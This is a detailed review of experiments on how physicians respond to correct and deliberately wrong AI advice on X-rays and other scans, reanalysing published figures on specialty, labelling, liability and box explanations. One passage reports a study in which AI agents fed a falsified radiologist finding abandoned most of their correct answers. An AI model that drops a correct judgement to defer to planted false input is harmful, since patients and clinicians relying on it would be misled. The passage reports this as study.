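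According to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, each clinician worked through nine vignettes, or short case descriptions. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician gave three answers per vignette, judging separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways). The first two vignettes came without AI and served as the baseline. The next six came with an AI model's predictions, and in three of those the model was systematically biased. The last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

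The researchers created the bias by training models to rely on something irrelevant. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. This differs a little from the errors Bernstein and colleagues planted by hand, because the biased model is still right about an 85-year-old who has pneumonia, and its errors go in a consistent direction that an alert clinician could in principle notice.

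Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were correct 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. The drop was slightly smaller for the half of the clinicians who also saw heat maps. Accuracy fell mainly because specificity fell, meaning that clinicians using the biased models more often diagnosed diseases that the patients didn't have.

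The clinicians were 14.2 points more accurate with the ordinary model than with the biased one. Compared with their unaided accuracy, which this experiment also measured, the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about four fifths of the gap, and the ordinary model raised it by only 2.9. The four-fifths share can't be applied to experiments without an unaided baseline, because it depends on how much room for improvement the clinicians had and how good the correct advice was.

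The hospital clinicians lost 11 points and the radiologists studied by Bernstein and colleagues lost 30 and 35, but the two experiments differ too much to rank the readers. The clinicians had a history, an examination and blood tests to weigh against the software's advice, while the radiologists had a single image. The clinicians also saw different patients with AI and without it, so part of their loss could come from differences in how hard the patients were to diagnose.

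A later experiment by the same group addressed that last problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 hospital clinicians on 45 patients, again with three possible diagnoses each. From a trained model's 135 predictions, the researchers set aside 28, of which only about 10% were correct. They compared clinicians' decisions on those 28 questions with and without the AI. Using the same questions for both matters because those a model gets wrong may be hard for everyone, and a baseline from easier ones would exaggerate the harm.

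Clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time (95% interval 47–75%), compared with 50% (36–65%) for those who saw the model's mostly wrong predictions (p < 0.001). Among physicians, treatment accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. Clinicians who saw the predictions gave unneeded treatments in 55% of the cases where that error was possible, compared with 40% without AI, and withheld needed treatments in 41%, compared with 31%. The researchers report that diagnostic accuracy, their preregistered main outcome, followed the same trend.

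In the two experiments on hospital clinicians, accuracy fell by 11 or 12 points, although one measured diagnoses and the other treatments. The agreement makes it somewhat less likely that the figure is an accident of one set of cases, but both experiments came from the same research group, covered one type of patient and used an online survey.

The 2025 experiment also suggests that reading with an AI that withholds its prediction is not equivalent to reading unaided. For a second group of clinicians, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the predictions on those 28 questions. The clinicians had to confirm that they understood this to mean the model was expressing no opinion. Their rate of unneeded treatment returned to the baseline of 41%, but they still withheld needed treatment more often than at baseline, in 42% of cases, the same rate as clinicians who had seen the wrong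 predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, or that the diagnoses still on the screen came to mind more easily.

An experiment that took its baseline from cases where the AI gave no output would therefore overestimate how many diagnoses physicians miss unaided, and so understate the harm of wrong advice. It is safer to measure unaided reading before the physicians have seen any AI output. Both groups of researchers did this, although it meant that the unaided readings always came first.

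## Whether radiologists are misled less than other physicians

A fair comparison requires radiologists and other physicians to read the same X-rays with the same advice. Gaube and colleagues ran such an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal or emergency medicine, and it is still the most direct evidence on the question.

### The same eight cases for both specialties

Of the 127 non-radiologists, 80 were internal medicine physicians and 47 were emergency physicians. All participants practised in the United States or Canada, and some were residents (physicians in specialist training). The radiologists had about seven years of experience on average, the emergency physicians six and the internal medicine physicians four. About two thirds of the radiologists were under 35, so many of them were early in their careers.

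All the physicians read the same eight cases online. Two of the cases, chosen at random for each physician, came with wrong advice. The physicians also had short patient histories and an image viewer that let them zoom and adjust the contrast.

Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists performed "40.10% better" with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 37.53% better. That wording could mean percentage points or a relative change. Other figures in the paper settle the matter. Among radiologists, 27.54% followed both wrong suggestions and 28.26% followed neither, which corresponds to 38 and 39 people and leaves 61 who followed one. Together they followed 137 of 276 wrong suggestions, or about 50%. Among the other physicians, 41.73% followed both and 17.32% neither, so they followed 158 of 254, or about 62%. (These totals are calculations from the published shares.)

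Radiologists were therefore right on about 50% of the cases with wrong advice. On the cases with right advice, they were right about 90% of the time if the published gap is in percentage points, but only about 71% if it is relative. The paper's statistical model gives a coefficient (log odds ratio) of 2.39 for the effect of right advice on radiologists, which means that right advice multiplied their odds of being right by about 10.9. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by about 9, but a rise from 50% to 71% multiplies them by only about 2.4, so the published gaps must be in percentage points.

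For the other physicians, the coefficient is 1.91, an odds ratio of about 6.8. The higher odds ratio for radiologists is weak evidence that the quality of the advice matters more to them, because odds rise steeply as accuracy nears 100%, and radiologists given correct advice were close to 100%. The two coefficients also differ by only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, which could easily be chance. Gaube and colleagues analysed the specialties separately, as planned, and did not test one against the other.

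### What the accuracy gap measures

The gaps of 40 and 38 points reflect how readily physicians in the two specialties accept advice in general, which was about equal. They do not show that the two specialties are equally easy to mislead. The researchers scored a physician as right for accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. A physician who accepted all advice would therefore have a gap of 100 points, while one who tossed a coin or always knew the answer would have no gap.

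Their ability to tell right advice from wrong is a separate measure, calculated as how often they accepted right advice minus how often they accepted wrong advice. The table shows both measures, based on the published shares and gaps.

| | Radiologists | Emergency and internal medicine physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Difference in acceptance | 41 points | 13 points |
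| Published accuracy gap | 40 points | 38 points |
| Cases right, out of eight | 6.4 | 5.3 |

Non-radiologists accepted wrong advice more often than radiologists did, but they also rejected correct advice more than twice as often. Over all eight cases, radiologists accepted about 80% of the suggestions and non-radiologists about 72%. Gaube and colleagues write that physicians with less expertise had the strongest tendency to agree with advice, but this holds only for the wrong advice.

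A later experiment supports this interpretation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians on the same cases, this time with only correct advice. A wrong answer therefore meant rejecting correct advice. Radiologists' odds of a correct answer were 2.2 times those of the other physicians (95% interval 1.4–3.5), so the less trained physicians again rejected more good advice.

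The non-radiologists scored about 66%, and the radiologists about 80%. A physician who accepted all eight suggestions without opening an image would have scored 75%. The non-radiologists made more mistakes by rejecting right advice (about 1.5 per person) than by following wrong advice (about 1.2). These results count against the idea that non-radiologists get chest X-rays wrong because they defer too much. Someone who can't reliably check an adviser described as "on par with experts" would reasonably have accepted more of its advice, including more of the wrong advice.

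Accepting every AI suggestion would still be a poor policy for a hospital, because the score treats a missed pneumothorax and a false diagnosis of pneumonia as equally bad, and the 75% results from the researchers' decision to make two in eight suggestions wrong.

Radiologists followed fewer of the wrong suggestions than other physicians did, by about 13 percentage points (rough 95% interval, 4 to 21 points). That advantage is real but limited for a patient whose X-ray is read by an emergency physician at night and a radiologist the next day. If both see the same wrong advice and react independently, both will follow it about 31% of the time. Images that are hard for one are probably hard for the other too, which would make the true figure higher.

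### Recognising bad advice and following it anyway

After each case, physicians rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the findings, how useful they found them, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. Gaube and colleagues averaged the four ratings. Wrong advice lowered the average by 1.00 point among radiologists and by 0.40 among the other physicians. The difference between these two drops is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

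The experiment that compared boxes with prototype images used the same eight cases and found a similar pattern. Its 132 radiologists and 88 other physicians rated the usefulness of each suggestion on a scale from −4 to 4. Radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than wrong advice, compared with 0.39 points for the other physicians. The article reports accuracy by specialty only for correct advice, so it does not show whether radiologists also made fewer errors when the advice was wrong.

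A physician who has just rejected a suggestion is unlikely to rate it as useful, and radiologists rejected more of the wrong suggestions than other physicians did. Part of the difference between the two groups' ratings therefore reflects how often they rejected wrong advice.

Radiologists still rated the wrong advice only one point lower on a seven-point scale, a strikingly small drop for an incorrect diagnosis. That average combines physicians who recognized the error with others who noticed nothing. Physicians in both specialties were also less confident when their final diagnosis was wrong. Gaube and colleagues suggest that if physicians already have some doubt, software that displays its own uncertainty might prompt them to look again. In their experiment, doubt alone often didn't lead physicians to reject the advice.

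### Whether some physicians are a susceptible type

Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they followed both wrong suggestions and "critical" if they followed neither. They classed 28% of radiologists and 42% of other physicians as susceptible. A hospital might conclude from these figures that many of its physicians can't resist wrong advice, and try to identify them.

Two cases per person are too few to support that. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of following any wrong suggestion, a quarter of them would follow both by chance, just as a quarter of people who toss a coin twice get two heads. If the other physicians each had a 62% chance, about 39% would follow both. The table compares the numbers of physicians with those expected by chance, again calculated from the published shares.

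| | Followed both | Followed one | Followed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, observed | 38 | 61 | 39 |
| Radiologists, if all were alike | 34 | 69 | 35 |
| Other physicians, observed | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Other physicians, if all were alike | 49 | 60 | 18 |

Each group has only about four more "susceptible" physicians than chance predicts. In either group alone, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in six or seven experiments. The combined result would occur by chance in about one in twenty, so physicians probably do differ somewhat in susceptibility.

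If some physicians always follow advice and everyone else in their specialty behaves alike, the observed numbers fit best when about 10% of radiologists and 18% of the other physicians always follow it. More than half of the physicians labelled susceptible would then be people who don't always follow advice but happened to be misled twice. The numbers fit equally well if there is no separate group that always follows advice and individual rates vary around the average, with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points.

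Luck would also explain why Gaube and colleagues could not predict which physicians were susceptible, because a physician's characteristics can't predict the part of a result that comes from chance. They tried years of practice, gender, attitudes to AI, self-reported knowledge of AI and two measures of professional outlook, and none of them worked.

The "critical" physicians also look ordinary. Of the 39 radiologists who rejected both wrong suggestions, 18 got all eight cases right, so the other 21 must each have rejected at least one right suggestion. If these 39 had accepted right advice as often as the average radiologist, about 21 would have had perfect scores. They did not reject all advice, and on this evidence they were not unusually skilled readers.

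None of this refutes Yu and colleagues' argument that AI affects individual radiologists differently. To test whether this holds for wrong advice, researchers would have to show each physician many more than two planted errors.

### What the scoring hides

Any rejection of wrong advice counted as correct, even if the physician then named another wrong disease. If the AI suggested pneumonia for a patient with pneumothorax, a radiologist who answered "pneumothorax" would score the same as an internist who answered "heart failure". Radiologists probably name the right disease more often after rejecting wrong advice, and if so, the 13-point difference understates their advantage.

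The rule could also be too strict. Physicians could accept a diagnosis "with a slight modification", and when the advice was wrong, the researchers counted this as following the advice, even if the modification corrected part of the error.

The experiment with boxes and prototype images gives some idea of how much the scoring rule matters, because its researchers scored physicians' final diagnoses. With wrong advice, those physicians were right about 25% of the time, compared with 44% for both specialties together under the rule used by Gaube and colleagues. They weren't weaker readers, since they did slightly better with right advice (89% against 83%). The boxes and prototype images may have made the advice harder to reject, but the 19-point difference still suggests that many physicians who reject a wrong diagnosis replace it with another wrong one.

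The lack of an unaided baseline is a more serious limitation, because without it we can't tell whether wrong advice reduced accuracy more among radiologists or among the other physicians. If radiologists would have been right on 85% of the cases unaided and the other physicians on 55%, wrong advice lowered radiologists' accuracy by about 35 points and the others' by about 17. Radiologists' accuracy would then have fallen twice as much, even though they made fewer mistakes. If the unaided figures were 65% and 60%, the drops would be about 15 and 22 points, so the other physicians' accuracy would have fallen more.

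Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out unaided reading. They argue that checking a suggestion is a different task from making a diagnosis from scratch, and that physicians who receive advice before forming an opinion only check the suggestion. This is a good reason to compare kinds of advice with each other, but a hospital can't use that comparison to learn which of its physicians the software harms. An unaided group would also have needed a different scoring rule, because a physician with no advice has nothing to reject.

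### The cases that misled most

Wrong advice lowered accuracy on all eight cases, but by very different amounts. The drop was large for two cases the researchers had chosen to test known blind spots. One showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up through the diaphragm into the chest and appears behind the heart on the X-ray. The other showed a small pneumothorax at the tip of the lung.

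A later experiment reused these two cases and listed the wrong advice for each. For the hernia, the wrong advice was "normal", which gave physicians no reason to keep searching. For the pneumothorax, it was pneumonia in the left lower lobe, at the opposite end of the lung from the air. After wrong advice, 10 of 48 physicians found the hernia and 11 of 58 found the pneumothorax. With right advice, about nine in ten were right on each case. Anchoring could explain both results, but so could a reader never looking behind the heart and having only the advice to go on.

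A third case was hard whether the advice was right or wrong. The patient had a broken rib, and the wrong advice suggested a lung nodule. Gaube and colleagues think that physicians may have taken overlapping ribs for a "pseudo-nodule". In the group's 2023 experiment, which gave only correct advice, the same case had by far the lowest accuracy. Many physicians evidently could not see the fracture even after reading that it was there.

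According to Gaube and colleagues, physicians should have reached the right diagnosis in each of the three cases if they had magnified the image and adjusted its contrast in the viewer. It is unclear whether they skipped this step because the advice seemed to make it unnecessary or because they were hurrying through an online survey. Some physicians in both specialties got every case right, so the online format didn't make the task impossible.

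Each physician saw wrong advice on two of the eight cases, so only about 35 radiologists and 32 other physicians saw it for any one case. With so few answers, a figure of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, which is too wide to show that wrong advice on a particular case misleads one specialty more than the other.

### Experience and newer comparisons

Specialty may be only a rough measure of practice in reading images. In the 2021 experiment, radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate over the eight cases, but experience made no detectable difference among the other physicians. This is plausible, because ten years in internal medicine may include little systematic training in chest X-rays. However, the accuracy result combines cases with right and wrong advice, and experience did not predict who followed both wrong suggestions.

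The evidence that experience protects radiologists is clearer in mammography. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Among inexperienced readers, 79.7% of ratings were correct when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, a drop of 60 points. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a drop of 37 points. If chest X-rays are similar, a study of mostly young radiologists would overstate how easily senior ones are misled. However, the experimenters made the first ten suggestions right to establish the AI's credibility, which may have made all the readers more trusting than physicians are at work.

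Newer chest X-ray comparisons mostly measure how AI affects overall accuracy. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader* (Robert, Sathyamurthy and colleagues, 2025) assessed how AI affects lung nodule detection by radiologists and non-radiology physicians. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 18 readers at a hospital in Taiwan looked for pneumothorax on 125 X-rays, first without a commercial AI tool and a month later with it.

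In the study by Ho and colleagues, three qualified radiologists improved from 0.908 to 0.933 with the AI tool, on an accuracy scale where guessing scores 0.5. Three recently graduated physicians improved from 0.711 to 0.832, and junior radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, from 0.607 to 0.837. The less trained groups gained more, but the AI alone scored 0.965, so they would have done much better by copying it. On one image where a fold of skin looked like a pneumothorax, some junior radiographers insisted on the false diagnosis even with the AI's help. Readers also rejected correct advice in the experiments by Gaube and colleagues. Ho and colleagues did not separate out the images that the AI misread, so we can't tell from their results which readers its mistakes misled.

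*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 survey of 231 emergency department physicians in Türkiye, can't show this either, because it included only X-rays that the software had read correctly. It does show how physicians without radiology training react when a correct suggestion contradicts them. On X-rays with a subtle pneumothorax, they initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After the software marked the pneumothorax, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of those cases but not in the other 128. The survey didn't ask for a revised diagnosis, and in some of the 128 cases the physicians may have accepted the finding but seen no need for a scan.

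An experiment with language models comes closer to the missing comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, Song and colleagues gave ten readers advice from a high-accuracy setup and a low-accuracy one on 100 chest imaging cases. Varying the accuracy of the advice can show whether experts are better at telling good advice from bad. But ten is a small number of readers to divide by expertise, and the cases mixed X-rays with CT, MRI and PET scans, which give physicians different ways to check the software's output.

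## Whether it matters that advice is labelled as AI

The physicians in most of these experiments believed that software had read the X-ray. That belief should matter if they defer to the software, but not if they anchor on the suggested diagnosis. To distinguish the two, an experiment must give two groups of physicians the same advice but attribute it to different sources.

### The same advice under two names

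In 2021, Gaube and colleagues tested the effect of the label by crediting human-written advice to either "CHEST-AI" or Dr. S. Johnson. Apart from the name, the descriptions of the adviser differed only in calling it a "well-trained" AI model or an "experienced radiologist". Each physician saw only one name, because the researchers thought that seeing both might lead physicians to adjust their ratings to fit their opinions about AI.

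The method works only if physicians believe that a person's words came from an AI system. Radiologists do seem to find human and AI output hard to tell apart. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* (2025), senior radiologists received unlabelled diagnostic material on newborns' brain scans and guessed whether an AI system or a junior radiologist had produced it. They were unsure in 48% of 1,519 cases. When they did guess, they were right 407 times and wrong 378 times, which is barely better than chance.

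Radiologists in the 2021 experiment rated advice 0.53 points lower on the seven-point scale when it was labelled as AI (p = 0.001). Wrong advice lowered their ratings by about twice as much. Among non-radiologists, the label lowered ratings by 0.22 points, which could easily be chance. Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion. But the gap between 0.53 and 0.22 is only 1.4 times its standard error, so the two groups may not differ in how they respond to the label.

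Two of the four questions that made up the rating were about the adviser itself. A radiologist could consider the findings equally useful from either source and still prefer to consult a person, who can answer questions.

The lower ratings had no clear effect on the diagnoses. The label did not significantly change accuracy in either specialty, and wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that physicians may have given the ratings they thought were socially acceptable.

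### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The label's effect on accuracy was not statistically significant in either group, so chance could explain it, but the true effect may still be large. The coefficient is 0.32 for radiologists (standard error 0.24) and 0.31 for the other physicians (standard error 0.18), and both correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.4. The 95% intervals run from 0.9 to 2.2 for radiologists and from 1.0 to 1.9 for the other physicians, so one of the two labels could have roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

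The model lets the label's effect differ between right and wrong advice, and the published coefficients cover only one of the two. The paper doesn't state which, but the standard errors can be used to infer it, because they shrink as the number of answers grows. Non-radiologists gave 762 answers after right advice and 254 after wrong advice, so the standard error should be about 0.17 for right advice and 0.26 for wrong advice. The published figure is 0.18, so the coefficients very probably describe right advice, which is the less worrying case.

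Adding the model's interaction coefficient (−0.29 for radiologists, −0.51 for other physicians) gives the label's effect when the advice is wrong. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the published figures.

| | Radiologists | Emergency and internal medicine physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Published label coefficient (standard error) | 0.32 (0.24) | 0.31 (0.18) |
| Odds ratio between the names, right advice | 1.4 (0.9–2.2) | 1.4 (1.0–1.9) |
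| Odds ratio between the names, wrong advice | 1.0 (0.6–1.7) | 0.8 (0.5–1.3) |

The label's estimated effect on how often physicians followed wrong advice is close to zero, but the intervals are wide. For radiologists, the interval extends about 12 percentage points in either direction. For the other physicians, it extends about 16 points in one direction and 7 in the other. Non-radiologists followed wrong advice about 13 points more often than radiologists did, so the experiment could have missed a label effect as large as the difference between the specialties. Pooling all 265 physicians narrows the interval to about 10 points in one direction and 6 in the other.

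The label may well have had some effect when the advice was right. The coefficient is almost the same for both specialties, and pooling them gives an odds ratio of about 1.4 (p ≈ 0.03). This is only a hint, because the researchers had planned to analyse the specialties separately and the pooled calculation was done after the fact.

The paper also leaves it unclear which label the hint favours. Wrong advice lowered the ratings, and its coefficient in the model of ratings is negative, as expected. It also lowered accuracy, but its coefficient in the model of accuracy is positive, so the researchers must have reversed something between the two models. If the second model predicted errors instead of correct answers, and nothing else changed, physicians given right advice were more accurate when it was labelled as AI.

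### When all the advice is right

The later experiment with only correct advice found an effect in that direction. Gaube and colleagues again attributed the advice to one of the two names, and each of the 223 physicians saw four cases with arrows pointing to the abnormality and four without. The analysis covers only six cases, because one patient was healthy and had no abnormality to point to, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another case.

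In the 2023 paper, physicians' ratings of AI and human advice differed by 0.03 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval −0.19 to 0.25), and the researchers write in their discussion that they found no convincing evidence of either aversion to AI advice or appreciation of it. These results don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, which would reverse the earlier finding.

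On images without arrows, the odds of a correct answer were 2.1 times as high (1.2–3.6) when the advice was labelled as coming from AI as when it was labelled as coming from a radiologist. On images with arrows, the ratio was about 1.2, although chance could explain the difference between the two ratios. Over all six cases, accuracy was 4.2 percentage points higher with the AI label among non-radiologists and 3.2 points higher among radiologists, but neither difference is significant by itself.

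The arrows also helped. When the advice was labelled as a radiologist's, they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.3 (1.4–3.9). Accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points among non-radiologists and 3.4 among radiologists, though the radiologists' gain could be due to chance. Both groups were most accurate when the advice had arrows and was labelled as AI, at 94.6% for radiologists and 86.8% for non-radiologists.

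Since a correct answer in this experiment meant agreeing with the advice, the result shows that physicians agreed more often when the advice was labelled as AI, but it can't show that they judged the advice better. The label will lead physicians to accept more wrong advice if it makes them readier to accept any advice, but less if it makes them study the image more closely.

Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice because they wanted to test an ideal adviser and feared that one or two mistakes in eight cases would make it look incompetent. They argue that their physicians would have followed wrong advice too, since physicians in the two experiments accepted correct advice about equally often. That argument is weak because expert and credulous readers both accept correct advice, and only their responses to wrong advice can distinguish them.

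The two experiments together give some evidence of how physicians rate an AI after it errs. Each physician in the 2021 experiment saw two wrong suggestions as well as correct ones, while those in the later experiment saw no wrong ones. For correct advice without arrows, the AI's average rating was 4.96 in 2021 and 5.28 in the later experiment. Dr. Johnson's ratings were almost identical, at 5.28 and 5.26. The researchers take this as a sign that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a human's, which is the original meaning of algorithm aversion. If they are right, many of the 2021 physicians noticed at least one planted error. However, the researchers did not assign physicians to the two experiments at random, and opinions of AI may have improved in the two years between them. Differences in physicians' self-reported attitudes toward AI and knowledge of it did not explain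 the AI's higher rating in the later experiment.

Radiologists in the later experiment were also 0.32 points more confident in their diagnosis, again on a seven-point scale, when the advice was labelled as AI. The researchers suggest that radiologists assume an AI examines the image differently from a person, so they treat its agreement as stronger confirmation. The extra confidence is justified only if the AI used different evidence. The published p-value for this difference (below 0.0001) seems to have been calculated as if each radiologist's six answers were independent, so the finding is less certain than the p-value suggests.

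### What changes besides the name

Giving CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson the same performance record makes the comparison fair, but it also gives them the same authority. Physicians who defer to any expert would follow both equally, so the similar error rates don't rule out deference. Crediting the same advice to someone of lower standing, such as a medical student, would test deference better. If a hospital relies on software instead of a colleague, that also changes when the advice arrives and whether the physician can question it.

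A 2026 experiment on AI agents (language models that can call other software) shows how easily the effect of a finding's source can be confused with the effect of how it is delivered. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, four Claude models answered yes-or-no questions about medical images, then received a false finding and answered again. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the model called or as a sentence credited to a radiologist. The most advanced model answered 13 questions correctly at first. It abandoned 10 of those answers after the sentence credited to a radiologist and 1 after the tool's output.

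The researchers don't claim that this difference shows a strong preference for human advice, because either the label or the format could explain it. The radiologist's finding came as a sentence in the conversation, while the tool's came as structured data. The models could also avoid the tool's false finding by not calling the tool, as one model did on 7 of 15 questions. To separate the causes, the researchers propose putting the machine's finding in a sentence and delivering the radiologist's through the tool. Language models are a poor guide to how physicians behave in any case, and few newer radiology experiments have varied the label on advice given to physicians.

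### Whether the AI's result stays on file

Bernstein and colleagues used the same AI label throughout and varied whether radiologists were told that the AI's result would be kept in the patient's file or deleted. The experimenter said this was the AI maker's policy and repeated it aloud on several cases, with phrases such as "AI in the patient's file says 'abnormal'". Three of the five radiologists had the "kept" session first, and the other two had the "deleted" session first.

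The table shows how often the radiologists agreed with the AI in each session when no boxes were shown. The figures for correct results come from Bernstein and colleagues' supplement.

| AI result | Readings | Agreed, result kept | Agreed, result deleted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Abnormal", patient healthy (wrong) | 40 | 86.0% | 80.5% | 0.03 |
| "Normal", patient has cancer (wrong) | 20 | 33.0% | 26.7% | 0.13 |
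| "Abnormal", patient has cancer (right) | 205 | 95.1% | 94.7% | 0.98 |
| "Normal", patient healthy (right) | 185 | 89.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

Bernstein and colleagues attribute the result in the first row to fear of liability. Their team's research with more than 1,300 mock jurors gives that fear some basis. Brown University reports that when a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, about 56% of jurors sided with the patient if the case involved no AI, 50% if the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the AI had found it. When the AI had also missed it, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results are wrong lowered the share from 50% to about a third.

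The experiment gives little support to the liability explanation. The significant difference, 86.0% against 80.5%, is about two of 40 readings. In a simple paired test, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only if at least six answers changed in one direction and none in the other. The published p-value of 0.03 therefore depends heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model.

The AI's correct results are also evidence against the idea that radiologists agree with it for legal protection. A radiologist who did so wouldn't know which results were wrong, and so should agree more often with all of them when the results stay on file. By a rough count from the table, the radiologists overruled the AI on correct results about 29 times in 390 readings when the results stayed on file and about 28 times when they did not.

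Fear of being sued should also make a wrong "Abnormal" harder to overrule than a wrong "Normal". The mock jurors were harshest on a radiologist who missed what the AI had found, whereas overruling "Normal" means ordering a scan, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. Patients react in a similar way, according to *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), an online experiment about lung scans. In that experiment, 47.9% of participants would follow a radiologist who judged the scan less worrying than the AI did, and 64.5% would follow one who judged it more worrying, about the same share as when the radiologist and the AI agreed. Yet in the X-ray experiment, keeping the AI result raised agreement by about the same amount for a wrong "Normal" as for a wrong "Abnormal".

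These objections apply to a record that the radiologists only had to imagine, and a real one might influence them far more. The researchers excluded one radiologist for doubting the cover story, and that radiologist had not even noticed the difference between the "kept" and "deleted" sessions.

The two sessions' instructions also differed in more than what they said about the patient's file. In the "kept" session, the radiologists were told that the researchers would keep their answers along with the AI's. They saw a sample score sheet that listed the two side by side, while the sheet in the other session had "not recorded" in the AI's column. They also believed that a senior colleague would compare their performance. A radiologist who agreed with the AI more often in the "kept" session may have been worried about looking foolish to that colleague, not about a court case. On the other hand,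 the sheet marked the AI's errors in red, which could have made the radiologists more sceptical of the AI.

The radiologists' confidence fits a defensive motive slightly better than persuasion, because people who agree to protect themselves should feel less sure than people who are persuaded. On the four cancers that the AI called normal, average confidence was 4.3 out of 5 unaided, 4.6 with AI when the result would be deleted, and 4.4 with AI when it would stay on file. But a difference of 0.2 points among five radiologists is very weak evidence.

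Hospitals have to decide which of their software's results to keep. An older survey of breast radiologists, described in AuntMinnie's *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS*, found that 72% rarely or never archived the marks from their detection software, and 81% worried that archived results could bring lawsuits or greater liability. In the American College of Radiology's *ACR Bulletin*, radiologists at Emory University ask whether results from newer AI that a radiologist judges wrong should go into the medical record, to the patient's other physicians and onto the patient's online portal. Deleting such results might make radiologists a little freer to disagree with the AI, but it would remove the evidence a hospital needs to check how often its software is wrong.

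## Whether boxes on the image make wrong advice more persuasive

Labelling advice as AI had no detectable effect on how often physicians followed it when it was wrong. Marks drawn on the image could matter more. If physicians accept a boxed finding without checking it, a box around healthy tissue should mislead more of them than the same wrong diagnosis in words. But a box also shows physicians where to look, and those who see nothing abnormal there have a good reason to reject the advice.

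A direct test would show physicians the same wrong advice with and without a box, but the best-known experiment on boxes compared them with another kind of explanation.

### Boxes against example images

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues recruited 220 physicians in the United States between April and September 2022. Three quarters were residents, and half had been in practice for three years or less. Each physician read the eight cases from the 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues. The advice was wrong in two cases, which were chosen at random. It supposedly came from "ChestAId", an AI tool that the researchers described as comparable to experts.

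For each case, the physician read a short patient history, studied the X-ray in an image viewer and called up the advice when ready. With the advice, about 100 physicians saw a box around the region that supported the diagnosis. The other 120 or so saw a prototype, an example X-ray with a note that the software had found it similar to the patient's. Three radiologists had prepared all the boxes and prototypes by hand. The physician could accept the suggested diagnosis, edit it, or discard it and write another.

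| | Boxes | Prototype images |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis after right advice | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Right diagnosis after wrong advice | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes made half as many errors as those who saw prototypes. More than half of that gain came from two cases where the abnormality is hard to find. With a box, 97% of physicians recognised the hernia behind the heart, compared with 80% of those who saw a prototype. For the broken rib, the figures were 64% and 46%. In the later experiment by Gaube and colleagues, arrows on correct advice also seemed to help most with this rib. The boxes therefore seem to have helped physicians find the abnormality rather than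 made them accept the advice blindly, although there was little room to improve on the easier cases.

The benefit of boxes also depended on the confidence figure shown beside the advice. Non-radiologists did better with boxes than with prototypes only when the displayed confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence especially sway non-radiologists, while prototypes shown with low confidence make radiologists especially sceptical. However, they had also drawn tighter boxes and picked more typical prototypes for the high-confidence advice, so either the confidence figure or the image could explain the difference. This result applies only to correct advice.

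### How much harm the experiment could have missed

When the advice was wrong, physicians with boxes were right 2.5 percentage points less often. If every answer is independent, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.236 × 0.764 ÷ 191 + 0.261 × 0.739 ÷ 238) ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 6 points in favour of boxes to about 11 points against them. Most physicians contributed two of these answers, which widens the interval a little if some people are generally easier to mislead. The researchers' own model, which allows for that, found no detectable difference either (p = 0.39).

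The article prints standard errors of about 1 percentage point for each of the two percentages, but with 191 and 238 answers they should be about 3, so the result looks far more precise than it is. The printed values match a calculation that divides by all 1,735 answers in the experiment instead of the number in each group.

The experiment was too small to settle the question. If a wrong box does as much harm as a right box does good, about 7.5 points, the experiment had a slightly less than even chance of detecting it. Researchers would need about 4,700 answers to wrong advice with each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points.

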